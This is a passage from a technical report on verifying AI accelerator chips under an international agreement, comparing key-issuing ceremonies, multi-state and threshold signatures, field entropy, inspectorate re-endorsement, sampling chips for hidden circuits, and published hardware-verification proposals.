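The published procedures for checking Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips don't require proof that a key or reference value is in a public log. None of the eight files that a verifier needs for an Intel quote is such a proof. AMD creates processor certificates on request and doesn't store them. These companies may keep internal records, or logs that they don't mention in these procedures, but neither would affect whether a chip passes.

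NVIDIA comes closest to a public log for firmware values, because its RIM Service publishes a list of its reference files. When IETF queried the service in April 2025, the response for one network card contained the signed file, its hash and the date of the last update, but no inclusion proof. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives instructions for checking only the file's signature and a chain of three certificates. NVIDIA could replace a file or remove it from the list, and a verifier that hadn't kept the old version would have no evidence of the change. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes similar files for the TPM values that each software release should produce.

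The industry is also still working out how to distribute this data. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, reported on a full-day workshop about getting endorsements and reference values to verifiers.

Outsiders could start a log of NVIDIA's reference values, with its own witnesses, without NVIDIA's help if the licence allowed them to republish the files. Each day, they could download every file on the list and log any that were new or changed. If the inspectorate's verifier rejected files that weren't in this log, NVIDIA couldn't supply special values to one data centre without making them public.

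Outsiders can't do the same for keys, because Intel and AMD provide a processor's certificate only to someone who already knows its identifier, and NVIDIA's GPUs store their own certificates. Chip owners could submit their certificates voluntarily, but the log would be incomplete, so a missing certificate would prove nothing. The two states could still use a log for the 10,000 declared accelerators. If the host logged their certificates on the day of the declaration and both states' witnesses signed the tree head, neither side could later alter the list without the other noticing.

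## Can several parties share the issuing of chip keys?

A public log exposes a false certificate only after the chipmaker has issued it. If other parties take part when a chip gets its key or certificate, the chipmaker can't produce a usable false certificate alone. Outsiders could watch the factory, co-sign the certificates, contribute part of each chip's secret, or certify chips again after delivery. The table compares how these arrangements deal with the kinds of misbehaviour that offline checking leaves possible.

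| Arrangement | What it stops the chipmaker from doing | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses in the factory | Exporting copies of keys, and certifying keys held outside chips | Predictable random numbers, backdoors, selective revocation | Permanent observers at every site that issues keys |
| Certificates that several states sign | Certifying alone, and revoking alone if revocations need the same signatures | Copied keys and backdoors | States can hold up supply |
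| A secret with several contributors | Signing with a copy of the factory secret | Backdoors that leak the finished key | A visit to each machine, and fuses that work only once |
| A second endorsement after delivery | Getting false certificates accepted, and disabling chips by revoking or refusing certificates | Copied keys, unless the chip also gets a new key | A visit to each machine, and a register to maintain |

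### Watching the factory

The best-known model is the ceremony that protects the internet's naming system, which translates website names into network addresses. Extensions called DNSSEC add signatures to the answers, and these signatures all depend on one root key. IANA, which manages the top of the naming system, uses this key in front of outside witnesses. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one witness explains that having witnesses there helps maintain public trust.

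IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the key that anchors trust in the DNS root zone to be kept inside hardware security modules. Three of seven officers must insert smartcards before a module will use the key. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to those that run the root zone. Every smartcard has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from who holds the cards. The operators encrypt backups of the key under a second key, which they split among seven people so that any five can recover it. If the operators lose track of a backup while moving it between sites, they must treat the keys on it as compromised and never put them into service.

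A chip factory could follow a similar procedure. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* covers chips that contain Caliptra, an open-source security block that chipmakers can build into their own products. Combined with the specification from the Open Compute Project, it gives this sequence:

1. The chip generates a 512-bit secret with its own random-number generator, and the factory burns it into the chip's fuses.
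2. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and produces a certificate request containing the public half.
3. The testing machine passes the request to a hardware security module.
4. The module checks that the request came from the chip, then signs the certificate.

Observers would have to confirm that the factory used the chip's own generator, because Caliptra also lets an outside device create the secret and write it in. They would check that the testing machine sent out only certificate requests, and that the module signed no more certificates than there were chips on the line. The check in the fourth step matters because, with Caliptra 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the module could have submitted a request for a different key. Version 2.0 protects the request with an authentication code that depends on a secret shared by the chip and the module, so anyone else who holds that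 secret could still forge a request.

Open Se Cura, another open hardware project, already assumes that the foundry and the company that tests the chips can't keep device secrets. An inspectorate would have to make the same assumption about the company that designs the chip.

Scale is the biggest difference from the DNSSEC ceremony. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists ceremony number 58 in July 2025, 15 years after the first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. That is about one every eight seconds. Observers can't watch each chip get its key, so they would have to examine and seal the testing machines, then check them for changes.

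Mistakes would also cost more. If observers lost sight of a testing machine for a day and applied IANA's rule, the chipmaker would have to discard or re-key about 11,000 GPUs, worth $330 million at the $30,000 each that the RAND paper assumes. A substituted chip key could also go unnoticed for years because only a few verifiers ever see a particular chip's key, whereas everyone uses the same DNSSEC root key and can compare copies.

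Even perfect observation can't rule out a rigged random-number generator. A chipmaker could design one with output that looks random but that it can predict. The chipmaker would then know every key without any secret leaving the building.

### Certificates that several states sign

Verifiers could require signatures from several states as well as the chipmaker's. The extra signatures are useful only if each state checks the chipmaker's list of chip keys before signing it, for example against its own observers' records or a sample of the chips.

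In the simplest version, each state signs the certificate with its own key, and the verifier counts the valid signatures. A rule that requires signatures from t of n possible signers is called t-of-n.

A threshold signature gives the same protection in a single signature that looks like an ordinary one. No party holds the whole private key. Suppose the key is 7, the value of the line 7 + 4x at x = 0. States A, B and C hold the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the key. For example, A and B can calculate it as 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. One share alone is consistent with any key. Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

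A and B can sign without ever putting the key together. The proof in the section on anonymous signatures used the formula s = r + c·f, where f is the secret, r is a random number and c is a hash that covers the message. Let c be 3, and let A and B pick the random numbers 5 and 8:

A sends 5 + 3 × (2 × 11) = 71

B sends 8 − 3 × 15 = −37

The sum is 34, which equals 13 + 3 × 7, the value that someone with the whole key and the random number 13 would have produced. Neither state learns the other's share, because the random numbers hide it. Practical schemes make the states commit to their random numbers first, since a state that chose last could use the others' choices to cheat. States can also create the shares jointly, so no dealer ever knows the key.

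If certifying a chip key takes t of n signers, any t of them can together certify a false key, and any n − t + 1 can block a genuine one by refusing to sign.

| Rule | Signers needed to forge | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

A 2-of-2 rule between two rival states makes forgery very unlikely but lets either state block certification of the other's chips. Adding a neutral third state under a 2-of-3 rule removes that veto, but the neutral state and one rival could then together forge certificates that the other rival's verifiers accept.

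Separate signatures suit rival states better than threshold signatures, because each state's verifier can require signatures from both its own government and the chipmaker, so no coalition of other states can deceive it. They also show who signed, which a threshold signature hides. Threshold signatures are more convenient where verification software can't change, because it needs only a new root certificate.

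The DNSSEC ceremony doesn't use threshold signing, because its three officers unlock a module that contains the whole key. Someone who broke into the module wouldn't need the officers. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an early plan for the DNS root, would have split the key itself among several root key operators.

The states could hash a batch of certificates into a Merkle tree and sign only the top hash. Four signing ceremonies a year would then cover 4 million chips, which would otherwise need a signature every eight seconds. Chips would leave the factory with the chipmaker's certificate and get the states' approval later, so production wouldn't have to wait. Only chips bound for inspected sites would need that approval.

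The same rule could apply to revocation. If verifiers ignored any revocation without t signatures, one government could no longer order the chipmaker to disable a rival's chips. But a leaked key would remain valid while the states argued. They could let any one state suspend a certificate for a week and require t signatures to make the suspension permanent.

### A secret that nobody knows in full

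Co-signers can't see whether the chipmaker kept a copy of a key. A copy is useless, however, if the chip's key also depends on numbers that the chipmaker doesn't know:

chip key = F(chipmaker's secret, host's number, inspectorate's number)

F is a one-way function that the chip computes internally. Anyone who lacks one of the three inputs can't compute the key. Combining the inputs also protects the key against a rigged random-number generator, provided that one of the other contributors picked a random number and kept it secret.

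Caliptra has the parts needed to share key issuing. Its Open Compute Project specification includes four 8-byte slots of "field entropy", fuses that the chip's owner can program after delivery. At the next restart, the chip derives a new identity key from the factory secret and all four slots. This protects the owner against someone who stole the factory secret before the chip arrived, and also against a chipmaker that kept a copy.

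The chip certifies its new key with its factory key, so anyone who has the factory secret can certify a false new key in the same way. Under the specification, owners should therefore not rely on the factory key alone when they enrol a chip. They must also protect enrolment from remote interference, for example by having someone plug directly into the machine. After that, they should accept only the new key they recorded at enrolment.

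In the inspected data centre, the owner is the host, which might be colluding with the chipmaker. If the host filled all four slots, it and the chipmaker could compute the key outside the chip. The host and the inspectorate could instead fill two slots each, so that each holds 16 secret bytes, too many for the other to guess. The specification doesn't describe this split, and the inspectors would have to enter their bytes without the host being able to record them.

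The inspectors would also want proof that the chip used their numbers. The output of a one-way function doesn't show what went into it, but a different kind of key derivation would provide that proof. A chip's public key is its private key x multiplied by a fixed point G, so if the inspectors have the chip add their number b to x, the new public key must equal xG + bG. They can calculate the new key from the old public key and b, then check the chip's signatures against it.

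A chip's key can be derived from several secrets that all come from one party. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, derives a chip's root key from one secret in fuses, one in flash memory and one built into the circuit, according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*. The chip's creator supplies all three, as well as the new owner secret the chip gets when it changes hands. A creator that kept records of these secrets could probably compute every key in the hierarchy.

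Field entropy also has practical drawbacks. Each fuse can be programmed only once, and the Open Compute Project doesn't expect second-hand buyers to find any slots left. The protection fails if someone reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, which could happen if the chip goes back to the chipmaker for repair. An inspectorate would therefore have to treat a repaired chip as a new one. Chips already in service can't gain the feature if they were made without the fuses.

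### A second endorsement after delivery

An inspectorate can also examine a chip during a visit, issue its own certificate for the chip's existing key, and have its verifier require that certificate. A false key that the chipmaker certified later would fail verification, because no inspector would have seen a machine that held it. If the chipmaker revoked a genuine chip for political reasons, the inspectorate could keep accepting it.

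Open designs allow several parties to share the issuing of chip keys. Caliptra lets an owner's certificate authority endorse any of several keys in the chip. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* explains that the creator's key endorses the owner's identity key, and that the owner's own authority can endorse it too. OpenTitan owners are expected to keep a register that links each creator identity to an owner identity, so that they can act when the creator revokes a certificate. Caliptra owners need a list of accepted keys because no general service exists for revoking the keys that a chip creates after delivery.

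The main burden is the inspectors' time on site. If enrolling a server with eight accelerators took 30 minutes, the data centre's 1,250 servers would take 625 hours, or 16 days for five teams working eight hours a day. The teams would need to return to enrol replacements, unless the host brought new servers to a joint checkpoint. If the inspectors programmed their share of the field entropy on the same visit and certified the resulting key, a copy of the factory secret would be useless too.

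Outsiders can share control over firmware in a similar way. Caliptra's firmware carries two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the owner. If the factory or the owner has burned the hash of the owner's key into the fuses, the chip runs only firmware that has both signatures. The chip also reports the owner's key in its certificate, so a remote verifier can tell whose approval the chip requires. A chipmaker ordered to send backdoored firmware to one country would then need the owner's cooperation.

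For the inspected data centre, the owner's key could be a 2-of-2 threshold key that the host and the inspectorate share. New firmware would then need approval from the vendor, the host and the inspectorate. This would give the two states a veto over the vendor's releases, but any delay in approving a security fix would leave known vulnerabilities open.

In OpenTitan, the creator alone signs the earliest software that can change after manufacture, and the owner signs the bootloader and operating-system kernel that follow. This gives owners more freedom than Caliptra's double signature, because they can write their own later stages, but the creator alone still controls an early stage that could undermine the rest. The creator can also have a say in who becomes the owner. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the creator or the previous owner must endorse a new owner's keys,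 depending on how the parties have set up the transfer.

The Open Compute Project reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors. NVIDIA contributed to the specification, which covers GPUs, but its GPUs aren't on the list of commitments.

### Taking chips apart

A chipmaker could follow every rule about keys and still build in a circuit that leaks them or makes the chip misreport its firmware. Inspectors can look for such a circuit by removing a chip's layers one at a time, scanning each with an electron microscope, reconstructing the chip's circuitry and comparing it with the published design. Semiconductor companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample.

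If a fraction p of the chips has been altered, one chip picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p. All n chips in a random sample are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of including at least one altered chip. When the altered fraction p is small, a sample of about 3/p chips gives the same 95%, so a rate of 0.1% calls for about 3,000 chips. The population size hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works almost as well for 4 million chips as for 10,000.

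If only one of the site's 10,000 accelerators has been altered, inspectors who sample 300 have a 3% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, they would have to destroy 9,500.

Sampling protects an inspectorate that counts chips much better than it protects a company that sends secrets to them. A host that wants to hide 2,000 accelerators' worth of computing needs many altered chips, and a sample of 14 would find one at least 95% of the time. Someone who wants to steal an AI model may need just one altered chip in the right server.

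The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognise only half, the share of chips they would identify as altered falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 samples give a 78% chance of detection. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by scanning a different layer in each of many copies. This works well if the chipmaker altered every chip. But if it altered one layer in 1% of the chips, only three of the 300 scans would cover that layer, and the chance of detection would drop to 3%.

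If the backdoor is part of the standard design, every chip contains it, so inspectors need only one chip, but the backdoor is hard to recognise. A match between the chip and the published design shows only that the chipmaker built what it published, so experts would also have to examine the design for hidden functions.

Inspectors can limit the work by scanning only the part of the chip that holds keys and signs reports. A Caliptra block occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, a tiny fraction of a large accelerator. The RAND paper warns that a chip could contain a trustworthy security block as a decoy, so inspectors also have to trace how the block connects to the rest of the chip. It also says that NVIDIA's GPUs use a broader-purpose processor for security instead of a dedicated region, which leaves more to examine.

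The sample has to come from the inspected site, because a chipmaker could send unaltered chips to a laboratory and altered ones to the data centre. The two sides can use a jointly generated random number to choose the serial numbers, as they did for the nonce. At $30,000 each, 300 accelerators would cost $9 million, not including laboratory fees.

### What proposals for AI agreements recommend

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes what it would take for one side of an agreement to trust chips it otherwise wouldn't. The designer would disclose the relevant parts of the design, and inspectors would confirm that manufactured chips match it by dismantling a random sample, overseeing production, or both. Specialists would then search the design for vulnerabilities.

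The paper calls for secure key generation and a way to revoke keys, so that the designer can't misuse its usual power to sign firmware. Revoking the designer's signing key would also block later security fixes, unless someone else could sign them. The paper also suggests that the two states produce their own reference values by jointly simulating a correct start-up inside protected hardware. It acknowledges that this hardware needs a trustworthy maker too.

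The paper doesn't say when this could be ready. It lists checking whether a scanned chip matches its design files as an open research problem, and says most of the problems it lists were receiving little or no work in early 2025. It warns that flaws in the silicon usually can't be repaired. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Because of these difficulties, the paper describes advantages of separating verification from the AI chip. A separate device could monitor the chip's network traffic or power use. Both states could agree on a simple, open design, supervise its manufacture and dismantle a random sample. If such a device held the attestation key, the states could issue its certificate themselves, without the accelerator's maker. However, the device could attest only to what it observed from outside, so it wouldn't show which firmware the accelerator was running.

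*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one approach of this kind, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A secure processor accompanies each AI chip, for instance inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The report estimates that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. According to the report, most other technical mechanisms would probably need years of research, and today's AI chips probably could not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Inspectors could start counting chips in person immediately, if the host let them in.

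Funding was small compared with the task. According to the RAND paper, grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees totaled $4.1 million in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million was expected for related hardware after an announcement in 2025. The upper total, about $14 million, would buy fewer than 500 of the accelerators the devices are supposed to monitor.
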